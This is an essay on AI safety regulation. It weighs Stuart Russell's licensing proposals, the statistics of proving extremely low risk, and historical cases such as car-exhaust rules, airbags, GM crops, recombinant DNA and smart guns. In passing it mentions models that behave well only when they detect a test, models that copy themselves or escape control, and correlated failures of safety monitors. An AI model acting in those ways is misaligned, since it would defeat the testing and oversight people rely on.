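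Russell's opening statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), proposed four rules. People would have a right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. No algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a human being. Developers would need a kill switch, and would have to use it if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Any system that broke the rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon, would have to be taken off the market. Russell expected developers to object that language models have no notion of truth, so preventing such behaviour is too hard. "This is no excuse," he told the senators. Two months later he suggested adding a fine of 10 per cent of the developer's annual revenue, according to Fortune (2023).

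Most of these rules are performance standards, and they cover particular behaviours because "safe" is hard to define for a general-purpose system. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that safety is simple to define for an aeroplane, because it should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. He accepts that a system could obey all his rules and still be dangerous. He also told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only systems threatening human existence.

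In July 2023 Stuart Russell mostly wanted to withdraw systems after they misbehaved. By December, in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for another Senate forum, he wanted developers to give regulators "proofs" before release that their systems would not cross certain lines, such as defaming people. That is much more demanding, because the evidence must cover behaviour that nobody has yet seen. The earlier version was also strict. A service that answered a billion questions a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance each time of defaming somebody, would break the rule about once a day.

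Russell argued again for approval before deployment at a webinar in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he paraphrased the companies as telling governments that, because the companies don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, governments may not impose one. He replied that this argument "wouldn't go down too well" for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He then imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean, but when asked for safety evidence, the breeders say they can offer none because they don't know how the birds work. Russell concluded that training a giant black box may not be an acceptable way to build AI, but not that people should give up on AI.

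He has since described the licence he wants as "a barrier across the track", which lifts when a developer demonstrates the necessary safety properties. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he contrasts this with merely slowing down, which he compares to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. The idea may have some official support. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell said in mid-2026 that the White House had begun talking to the major laboratories about a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's for approving medicines.

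It is not entirely clear whether Russell's requirements would apply when a system is built or only when it is released. He told NDTV about preconditions for releasing a system, like those for aeroplanes and medicines. But in the same interview he wanted "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody could build, let alone deploy, the type of system that escapes human control. A requirement that applied only at release would leave laboratories free to train and study such a system, while one that applied to construction would not.

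### The critics' answer

Critics reply that the comparison with aircraft omits the most important fact, that aircraft makers know how to comply. If no known method satisfies an AI rule, officials must refuse every application, which means enforcing a ban. Russell's "so be it" seems to accept that outcome. On this view, his argument may justify a ban but cannot show that the rule is not a ban.

It matters whether a standard that nobody can meet is called a ban, because standards and bans need different justifications. A government that imposes a costly standard has to show that the extra safety is worth the cost of compliance. If nobody can comply, it has to show that the extra safety is worth giving up the activity, including any medicines, software or scientific results it would have produced.

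Aviation history also partly supports the critics. The United States began certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew, by which time builders had learned a good deal from crashes. If Congress had demanded the safety of a modern airliner in 1910, no aircraft would have qualified. Russell's supporters can answer that an early aeroplane endangered only its pilot and a few people underneath, so society could accept learning from crashes. That answer works well for AI systems that might kill millions, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that defames somebody.

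Russell told Handelsblatt that a letter he had signed calling for a stop to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least equal to people in every respect, was not meant as a demand for a ban. He said AGI should come only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a conditional prohibition, has nearly the same terms. Russell is thinking of when those conditions are met, whereas his critics are concerned with the years before then.

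### Four reasons why a developer might fail

A standard is a de facto ban on an activity when nobody who wants to carry out the activity can meet the standard with available methods at a cost they could afford. A standard can be a de facto ban on releasing a model but leave people free to train one. It can also stop being a ban over time, since a requirement that nobody can meet this year may be routine in ten years, even if its wording stays the same.

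Some standards are impossible to meet even in principle. Russell told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level of risk for human extinction would probably be zero. No engineer can demonstrate zero risk for any real machine, so a law that required it would be a permanent ban. But an engineer can write a particular program in a way that allows a proof about its behaviour. Rice's theorem is sometimes cited as proof that every demand for guaranteed safety is equally impossible to meet, but it does not rule out such proofs. Henry Rice showed in 1953 only that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour.

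Other standards can't be met with today's methods but might be met later. Russell proposed in 2023 that providers must have a "demonstrably effective mechanism" for terminating a system and any copies it has created. Developers have no reliable way to terminate copies that a model has made on machines they don't know about. Engineers might find one, for example by designing chips that refuse to run unauthorised models. Legislators sometimes set such a requirement with a deadline, hoping to force engineers to invent a way to meet it.

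A standard may also be impossible for some developers and easy for others. In his December statement, Russell wanted every copy of an open-source system to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply fairly easily, but a developer that publishes weights could not, because anyone who downloads them can delete the code. The rule would therefore ban publishing weights in practice, though the same model could still be offered as an online service. A legislator might want that result, but would then have to defend the rule as a ban on open release. High fixed costs can divide developers in a similar way, because they weigh most on small laboratories.

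In the remaining case, the system may already be safe enough, but its developer can't show it. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that the requirements for critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A regulator who refuses such a system may be refusing a harmless one. The developer needs better evidence, and improving the system may not help.

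### Why testing cannot show a risk of one in 100 million

Russell's limit on the risk of extinction is an example of this last case. According to Stellar Moments, he has suggested a limit of perhaps one in 100 million a year. He starts from the limit for nuclear power stations and makes it stricter, because extinction is worse than a meltdown. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he used this reasoning to reach a range of one in 100 million to one in a billion.

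In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell gives the nuclear limit in Europe as one in 10 million a year. He compares this with the 10 to 20 per cent risk of extinction that some AI companies acknowledge, and the 60 or 70 per cent that some of their engineers privately expect, and says the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That factor fits his own stricter limit of one in 100 million better than the nuclear one, since 10 to 50 per cent is 10 to 50 million times one in 100 million. It is also very rough, because it compares a yearly limit with people's guesses about the whole future of the technology.

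A developer could try to show that a system meets the limit by running it and waiting for failures. By the same arithmetic used earlier for stop commands, 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* a year requires about 3 ÷ *p* years without a failure. For a limit of one in 100 million a year, that is 300 million system-years. The last column of the table shows how long the test would take if a million copies ran at once and each counted as a separate test.

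| Limit on the failure rate | Running time without failure | Time with a million independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 300 years | Under 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 years | 11 days |
| 1 in a billion an hour, the usual limit for catastrophic failures of airliner systems | About 340,000 years | About 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million a year, Russell's figure for nuclear plants | 30 million years | 30 years |
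| 1 in 100 million a year, his figure for extinction | 300 million years | 300 years |

In the same units, Russell's proposed limit on extinction risk is nearly 900 times as strict as the limit for airliners. The last column may still look encouraging, because a company that could run a billion copies would need only about four months.

But this calculation wrongly assumes that the copies are fully independent tests. A thousand light bulbs that burn for a year provide a thousand bulb-years of evidence because each bulb wears out in its own time. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so giving them all the same task largely repeats one test. Giving them different tasks helps, but only with flaws that those tasks can reveal.

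Suppose there is one chance in 100 that a model has a flaw that appears only in some rare situation, such as a war that cuts its data centre off from its operators. The situation has one chance in 1,000 of arising in any year, and it does not arise during the test. Every copy passes, however many there are. The yearly risk from this possible flaw is still

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

which is a thousand times Russell's limit. Another billion years of clean running in ordinary conditions would leave it unchanged. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would have a flaw of this kind. There is a more basic problem with extinction, since nobody can observe that failure in a test and then correct it. Testers have to look for something milder that might lead to it, such as an escape, and then estimate how often one leads to the other.

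Developers might try to reach the target by combining safeguards. If two monitoring programs each miss one dangerous action in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. But if the second program misses one in 100 of the actions that the first has missed, the pair will let through one in a million, a hundred times as many. Two monitors built from similar models and trained on similar data might well share more than one in 100 of their mistakes.

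Engineers had proposed making conventional programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that one version's errors would not affect the others. Butler and Finelli, at a NASA research centre, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no experiment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at such extreme levels of reliability. Checking that two versions fail together less than once in 100 million runs would take about 300 million runs of the pair without a joint failure, which is the testing that the second version was supposed to avoid. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures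 were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, nevertheless found clear evidence that using several versions is somewhat more reliable than using a single version.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. If engineers know nothing about a program except that it has run for *T* years without failing, the chance that it will run for another *T* years without failing is only about even. The chance of a failure in the next year is roughly 1/*T*, so reducing that chance to one in 100 million would take about 100 million years of failure-free operation. Engineers usually do know something else, such as how the program works, and that knowledge lets them claim more than the test record alone supports.

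### What aviation does instead

The limit of one in a billion an hour prompted Littlewood and Strigini's paper, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Airliners have nonetheless flown with software in critical roles for decades. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or the rate at which testers find bugs. Its stated reason, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, is that the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". Certifiers get around this problem mostly by relying on process. Developers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code thoroughly.

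This weakens the aviation comparison as support for Russell. Aircraft makers do show that they have met the safety requirements, but for software those requirements do not include a statistical demonstration that the risk is below one in a billion. Requiring AI developers to demonstrate statistically that the risk is below one in 100 million a year would impose the kind of test that proved unworkable in aviation and was replaced. But AI developers could not simply adopt aviation's process, because it depends on engineers knowing what each part of a program is for. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not help build a pathogen" to particular numbers among a trillion parameters, and Russell's giant birds are a fair description of that difficulty.

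When testing can't show that a system meets a target, the developer needs an argument that covers untested situations. A mathematical proof can provide one by showing that a program satisfies a precise requirement for every input of a stated kind. A simple enough design can also make such an argument possible. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) chose techniques they could describe completely in mathematics over more powerful ones they could assess only by simulation and testing. They gave up some performance so that they could show the system would work. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend making this choice at the start, because formal verification is practical only if engineers have designed the system for it.

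Another approach is to set a lower reliability target for the part that engineers cannot fully analyse. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a software-based emergency shutdown system and a simpler backup that doesn't use software. With the backup in place, the safety target for the software was about one failure in 10,000 demands. By the same arithmetic, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support that claim, and a computer can run that many. A regulator could set requirements for an AI model in this way if something simpler, such as a physical limit on what the model can control, prevented the worst outcomes. The safety argument would then depend on the simpler part continuing to work even if the model tried to get around it.

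Nobody has yet proved that a frontier model will never cross one of Russell's lines. A standard that required such a proof today would be a de facto ban on releasing large language models, although a chess program or a narrow medical tool might pass. Russell accepts something close to this when he says the present method of construction may not be feasible. He also admitted in 2023 that his own preferred designs were not ready to serve as a required template.

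One of Russell's proposals could extend the effect to research. He has suggested replacing computers that run anything not known to be malicious with computers that "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". Each program would carry its own proof of safety, and the hardware would check it. He sees an advantage in needing no licensing authority. But scientists could not use these machines to run a model that lacked such a proof, even to study it. Unless the designers made an exception, the research needed to find the proof might have to take place on older computers.

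### Two disputed cases

Russell's critics predict that a strict approval system would become a ban in practice. Similar disputes have arisen over genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States.

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops after October 1998 without passing a law against them. A company that wanted to sell one applied to a member state, which assessed the product, and other governments could object before a joint decision. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing the products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed and attributed the delays to the circumstances of each application.

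In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium on approving genetically modified crops between June 1999 and August 2003. There was no written decision, so the panel inferred the moratorium from officials' statements and from what had happened to the applications. It found that the EU had broken the rules by unduly delaying the completion of its approval procedures. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or hold that the EU had to approve them. The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that better legislation was coming. The panel replied, in effect, that an authority short of evidence can refuse an application or attach conditions, but it can't postpone every decision indefinitely.

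The EU's own scientific advisers had given favourable opinions on many of the products in this case, so the test was not impossible to pass. Approval stopped because governments stopped completing the procedure, which companies could not fix with better science. The stoppage also appears to have affected research, which the moratorium did not cover. In a 2003 review for the European Commission, Karine Lheureux and colleagues found that notifications of field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, and that most of the companies that answered their survey had cancelled research projects. The companies blamed uncertainty about regulation and the market, though consumer hostility would have hurt the market in any case. Approvals resumed in 2004. Since 2015 the EU has let member states openly prohibit the cultivation of approved crops on their territory, and many have done so.

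American nuclear licensing is harder to classify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor licensed more than 100 power reactors, so the standard could be met, but the NRC authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Critics say that regulation made reactors too expensive to build. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in 1990 that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Regulators often changed the rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. *Expediting Civil Nuclear Power in the UK*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, draws on the work of the American engineer Jack Devanney, who argues that nuclear power is "inherently cheap" and that the regulatory regime makes it expensive.

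Other researchers blame safety rules less for the rise in costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in the construction costs of American plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs, since inspections and design changes need supervisors. Growth in American demand for electricity also slowed, from about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis to much less afterwards, and utilities were cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

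The four reactors that the NRC approved in 2012 do not settle the argument. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned their two during construction in 2017. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, after their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Critics can point to the price as evidence that the rules permit reactors in principle but not in practice, while defenders can reply that the builders got their licence and then managed the project badly. The number of licences is poor evidence for either side, because the NRC could not approve reactors that nobody had asked to build.

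### Telling a hard standard from a disguised ban

These cases suggest asking the sponsors of an AI rule to describe an application that the authority would have to approve, including the system, the evidence its developer would submit, and roughly what that evidence would cost. If they can do so only for a chess program, the rule is for now a de facto ban on frontier models. Russell's behavioural rules do better here than a bare demand for safety, because a tester at least knows what to look for. A developer could collect meaningful evidence that each attempt to make a model help with a biological weapon has at most a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, but not that no attempt will ever succeed.

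A rule also needs to specify what happens to an applicant who complies. The European crop companies had no assurance of a decision. An AI licensing law could require one by a fixed date, with written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Legislators would still have to decide what happens if the authority misses the date. Automatic approval would prevent delays from becoming a moratorium, but it might also allow the release of a dangerous model because the authority was short of staff.

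The nuclear dispute suggests that the stability of a requirement matters. If a regulator tightens the rules each time a developer comes close to meeting them, the developer may never finish, even though each version was possible to meet. Congress could have officials judge each application by the rules in force when it was submitted, unless they identify a serious new danger. This would be awkward in AI, where such a danger may well appear before the decision. Officials would also need to record applications, withdrawals, delays and costs, because approvals alone would not show whether developers had failed the standard, given up on the process or lost interest.

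It also matters whether a rule permits the research needed to comply with it. Requiring a licence for release still allows that research. Requiring proof of safety before training, as the top tier of Aguirre's plan does, could block the research needed to produce the proof, so the requirement would remain impossible to meet. People who believe that the training run is itself the dangerous step will want the stricter rule anyway, but they are then asking for a conditional prohibition and should argue for it as one.

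The two sides' motives are less informative, but one can detect a disguised ban by asking whether a standard's supporters would allow a system that met it. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence would not, unless the public also strongly agreed. Russell apparently would, since he expects that developers will eventually build provably safe AI and that governments can then require it. A similar question for opponents is whether they would accept any standard that kept a current product off the market.

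For now, requiring developers to meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million to get a licence would keep every frontier language model off the market. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone may find that reasonable. Sarah Erfani, a University of Melbourne professor who appeared on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". People who share her view could still favour compulsory testing for present models, with limits loose enough that developers could show they meet them.

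## Laws that required technology before it existed

Several American laws have set standards that companies could not meet when the laws passed, on the expectation that they could by the deadline. The economists Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Such a standard bans nothing before its deadline, because companies may keep selling their existing products. Whether it then becomes a de facto ban depends on whether the technology has arrived and, if not, on how the government responds.

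### How a technology-forcing rule works

A technology-forcing rule sets a target beyond current practice, a deadline for meeting it and a penalty for missing it. It usually also lets someone postpone the deadline or relax the target if the technology is not ready in time.

The penalty has to make research worth paying for. Suppose a research programme costs *R* and has a chance *s* of success, the penalty is *F*, and the company puts the chance that the government will really impose it at *q*. Roughly, the research pays only if

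*R* < *s* × *q* × *F*

A company facing a $10 billion penalty gains from a $500 million research programme with an even chance of success only if it believes the chance of enforcement is above 10 per cent. Otherwise it does better to skip the research and lobby for a delay. Raising the penalty doesn't always help, because a government is unlikely to carry out a threat that would close its largest industry, and the industry knows this.

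The rule can be a performance standard, or a prescriptive one that names a technology engineers have not finished developing. Either way, officials have to judge how much an industry can invent, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. If officials misjudge this, companies may spend heavily on something that does not work. A ban can also force invention when it covers one ingredient of a product that people still want. After the United States banned ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in most aerosol cans, companies developed other propellants and new pump sprays. Lee and colleagues count this among the best-known successes of technology forcing.

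### Car exhaust and the Clean Air Act of 1970

Federal limits on car exhaust in the late 1960s had to match what was already feasible. Carmakers therefore had little reason to develop better devices, which would probably have brought stricter limits. In 1967 the cabinet secretary responsible said that the technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls. This history comes from *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had to decide what Congress could expect of the industry.

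In amendments to the Clean Air Act that became law on 31 December 1970, Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted the first two targets into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and published the test procedure at the same time. A manufacturer could not sell a model that failed the test, and could be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold illegally.

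Ford told Congress in 1970 that it could not continue producing cars after 1 January 1975 with the technology of the day, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. Congress passed the emissions targets anyway but added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that effective technology was not available. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest, and an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences had to be consistent with the company's claim.

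Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in spring 1972. The EPA knew much less about emission controls than they did. Vinsel adds in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit had created an "information vacuum" by forbidding carmakers to share their research with one another. The agency therefore subpoenaed other carmakers and the makers of catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. The converter makers had a product to sell, so they had less reason than the carmakers to call the target impossible.

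The inquiry produced results from 500 test cars. Only one car met both limits, and nobody had driven any of them for 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. The EPA nevertheless refused all five applications on 12 May 1972, because it predicted that the companies could succeed in time. Its prediction rested on a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

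To estimate what Ford's cars would emit as they aged, the EPA multiplied their emissions at 4,000 miles by about 0.8, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner over time. The National Academy of Sciences multiplied by 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would end at 0.24 grams by the EPA's figure and pass, or at 0.75 grams by the academy's and fail. The academy had concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available, although the larger manufacturers might manage it under certain conditions.

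The manufacturers went to court, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges rejected the argument that "available" technology meant technology that already existed, so the agency could count on further progress before production began. But they found that the agency had used a prediction to outweigh tests on real cars without properly explaining its assumptions or estimating how wrong the prediction might be.

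The judges also compared the harm of wrongly granting a delay with the harm of wrongly refusing one. An EPA official had argued that the agency could later relax a standard that proved impossible, but probably could not restore one that it had suspended without need. The judges doubted that relaxing a standard at the last minute would be harmless. Ford was ahead of General Motors and might by then have equipped its factories to comply. If officials relaxed the limits because General Motors could not meet them, Ford would be left selling cleaner cars that drove less well. Threatening a shutdown was also unrealistic, since about one American job in seven depended on the car. A year's delay would add little pollution, because 1974 models already emitted 80 per cent less hydrocarbons and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. The court concluded that wrongly refusing the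 delay was the greater risk. It also thought that a limited "safety valve" would make the rest of the law easier to enforce strictly.

The EPA granted the extra year in April 1973, but it imposed interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with stricter ones in California. Almost all carmakers fitted catalytic converters to meet the 1975 rules, according to the California Air Resources Board. After further postponements, the 90 per cent cut in hydrocarbons applied in 1980, five years late, and the cut in carbon monoxide in 1981, six years late. Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

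Detroit's carmakers were therefore right that they could not meet the original limits on time, but wrong to suggest that production would stop. Yet by 1973 Honda had shown that a small car with its redesigned CVCC engine could meet the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter. Honda could comply this way because Congress had set emission limits without specifying a device to meet them.

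Congress also had some reason to expect that converters would work. Carmakers and chemical companies began researching them in the 1950s, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, which was a serious obstacle that carmakers could not control. The EPA removed this obstacle by requiring suitable petrol to be on general sale by July 1974. Buyers eventually paid for the improvement, and the agency later put the cost of the full 90 per cent cut at $746 a car.

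It is harder to say how much of the invention would have happened without the law. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell examined patents in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011) and found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated under the standards. Their earlier paper counted 2,108 patents on emission control between 1968 and 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when the federal limits hardly changed, and rose again in the 1990s, when they became stricter. This timing supports the view that regulation drove the research, but patents vary greatly in value, and no comparable car industry operated without such a law.

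### Airbags and the test dummy

The Department of Transportation tried to force another technology on the same companies at about the same time. In 1969 it proposed requiring cars to protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, such as fasten a belt. Only 20 to 30 per cent of people wore lap belts then. After several revisions, the rule required this "passive" protection for every occupant of cars built from August 1975. The rule did not mention airbags, but the manufacturers all maintained that only airbags could meet it.

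Chrysler, Ford and others challenged the rule. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio, held that the department could require companies to develop technology that did not yet exist. The judges reasoned that if officials could require only devices that had already been developed, cars would become safer only when manufacturers chose to make them safer. The court added that a standard could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, and that officials should reconsider the deadline if development fell behind.

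The companies won on a different point, the specifications for the crash-test dummy. To test a car, engineers crashed it with an instrumented dummy inside and measured the forces on the dummy's head and chest. The specifications allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. They also allowed too much variation in the head and chest. The engineering committee that wrote them had intended them as a guide for research. By law, safety standards had to be "stated in objective terms", which the judges took to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions. They held that the government could require a company to invent a safety device, but not to invent the test for it at the same time. They struck down the dummy specifications and told the department to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after it had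 published better ones.

Engineers know how to work towards a device that does not yet exist. They build a prototype, crash it, measure the result and change the design, and they learn from each failure because the measurement stays the same. Without a consistent measurement, they cannot tell whether a better result came from the design or from a change in the crash-test dummy. Suppose one laboratory's dummy reads 10 per cent too high and another's reads 10 per cent too low. A car whose true reading is 95 per cent of the legal limit would fail at the first laboratory with 104.5 per cent and pass at the second with 85.5 per cent. Its maker might get a better result for less money by changing laboratories than by improving the airbag.

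A penalty is also hard to justify when the measurement is unreliable, because a company may do everything right and still fail the test. The department had promised not to penalise a manufacturer if its test results differed from the government's only because of the dummies. The judges called this promise "illusory", since officials would still have to decide what had caused the difference.

A regulator needs a test that is repeatable and also a good guide to the harm the standard is meant to prevent. A crash dummy made of solid steel would give consistent readings but reveal very little about what happens to a person. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the department's dummy predicted human injuries, because it had already rejected the dummy as unreliable.

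Judge William Miller, who dissented in part, feared that his colleagues had indefinitely postponed a device that would save lives. He would have separated the injury limit from the test method, and he thought the government could make the industry help develop the test. Companies that build a device often know most about how to test it, but they also have a reason to prefer a test they can pass.

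The measurement problem was easier to solve. The department published detailed specifications for a better dummy in August 1973, eight months after the judgment, but drivers waited much longer for airbags. Successive administrations postponed, revived and cancelled the requirement for passive protection, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. General Motors had offered airbags as an option from 1974 to 1976 but sold only about 10,000. In 1988, Chrysler became the first company to make them standard in all its domestic cars.

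Gerard and Lave attribute the different results for exhaust and airbags mainly to how the government implemented each rule. The EPA could grant only a short delay without a new act of Congress, whereas the car safety agency could move its own deadline. Lobbying the safety agency was therefore more likely to work, which means a lower *q* in the formula above. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation assumes both technologies were ready in time. Carmakers had put some airbags on the road by 1973, but that does not show that they and their suppliers had solved the engineering problems.

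Patents on airbags and seat belts also rose as safety requirements became more costly to meet, so the airbag rule may have encouraged inventions that carmakers then left out of their cars. Following the policy scholar John Graham, Lee and colleagues attribute the airbag's return in the late 1980s to customers' growing interest in safety. Regulation surely played some part too, since a 1984 federal rule was by then phasing in automatic protection.

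Both courts also considered vehicles that could not comply. A soft-top convertible cannot keep a dummy inside when it rolls over, and the Sixth Circuit told the department to reconsider because Congress had not meant safety standards to eliminate convertibles. The D.C. Circuit was less protective, holding that the Clean Air Act would be satisfied if carmakers could meet the general demand for new passenger cars, even with fewer models and engines to choose from. It exempted light trucks because it found that Congress had never intended to include them. A technology-forcing rule can set a standard for most of an industry while banning some of its products, and legislators would do well to decide beforehand which products they are willing to eliminate.

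### Recombinant DNA and the weakened bacterium

Biologists also needed a safety tool that did not exist, but they decided to postpone the most worrying work until they had it. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species and grow the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The halt was voluntary, but scientists seem to have observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace most of the halt with precautions that increased with the expected risk.

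On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research. They applied to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to comply (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). A university that ignored them risked losing its grants.

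The guidelines set a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each type of experiment (Talbot 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Physical containment meant measures such as safety cabinets and controlled airflow. Biological containment meant using a bacterium that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

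The 1976 NIH guidelines permitted some experiments, such as inserting random fragments of mouse or rat DNA, only in *E. coli* weaker than ordinary laboratory strains. No more than about one in 100 million of the bacteria could maintain the inserted DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. *Appendix I* of a later edition sets the same limit where a virus carries the DNA into the bacterium, and it requires the NIH director to certify such systems before anyone uses them. No such system had been certified when the guidelines took effect, so even well-funded laboratories with the best safety cabinets had to wait.

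Roy Curtiss's team at the University of Alabama in Birmingham bred one strain to meet the requirement, χ1776, which died without a nutrient that the human gut does not provide. NIH certified the first systems of this type within about a year of issuing the guidelines, and the experiments could then begin. The guidelines had replaced a general halt with a standard for most work, but this class of experiments remained halted until NIH certified a system. In effect, these experiments were banned until they met a condition that one official could check.

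The limit of one in 100 million resembles the one Russell has suggested for the yearly risk of extinction, but biologists could test whether a strain met theirs. By the arithmetic used earlier for stop commands, they would need about 300 million cells without a survivor for 95 per cent confidence, and a millilitre of dense culture contains more than that. The cells of one strain share the same weaknesses, as copies of a model do, so the result applied only to the conditions tested. NIH specified laboratory conditions meant to represent the natural environment, and somebody had to judge whether they did. But the testers could safely find out whether the bacterium was weak enough by counting survivors, without causing an outbreak.

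The wait frustrated scientists who were competing with one another. In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and in 1983 Talbot still described the risks of the research as hypothetical. Some scientists concluded that the precautions had been unnecessary, while others thought that finding this out had justified a short delay. The lack of accidents does not show whether the precautions were needed, because either harmless experiments or effective containment would explain it.

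### New Jersey's smart-gun law

The car laws set a fixed date for the technology, but New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 made its deadline depend on when the technology went on sale. The law aimed to encourage "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire. Three years after such guns became available for retail sale, dealers would have to stop selling ordinary handguns, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 101* (2019), a statement on the bill that replaced the law. Availability anywhere in the United States was enough to start the countdown, as MPR News reported in *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014).

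The first shop to sell a smart gun in Texas could therefore have triggered a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey, so people who opposed that ban had a reason to keep smart guns out of every shop in the country. By 2014 the German company Armatix was selling a pistol in Europe that fired only when the shooter wore a watch that sent it a radio signal. Dealers in California and Maryland who had planned to stock it backed out after protests and threats. Later that year, New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the pistol did not meet the law's definition, because someone other than the wearer could fire it if the watch was close enough.

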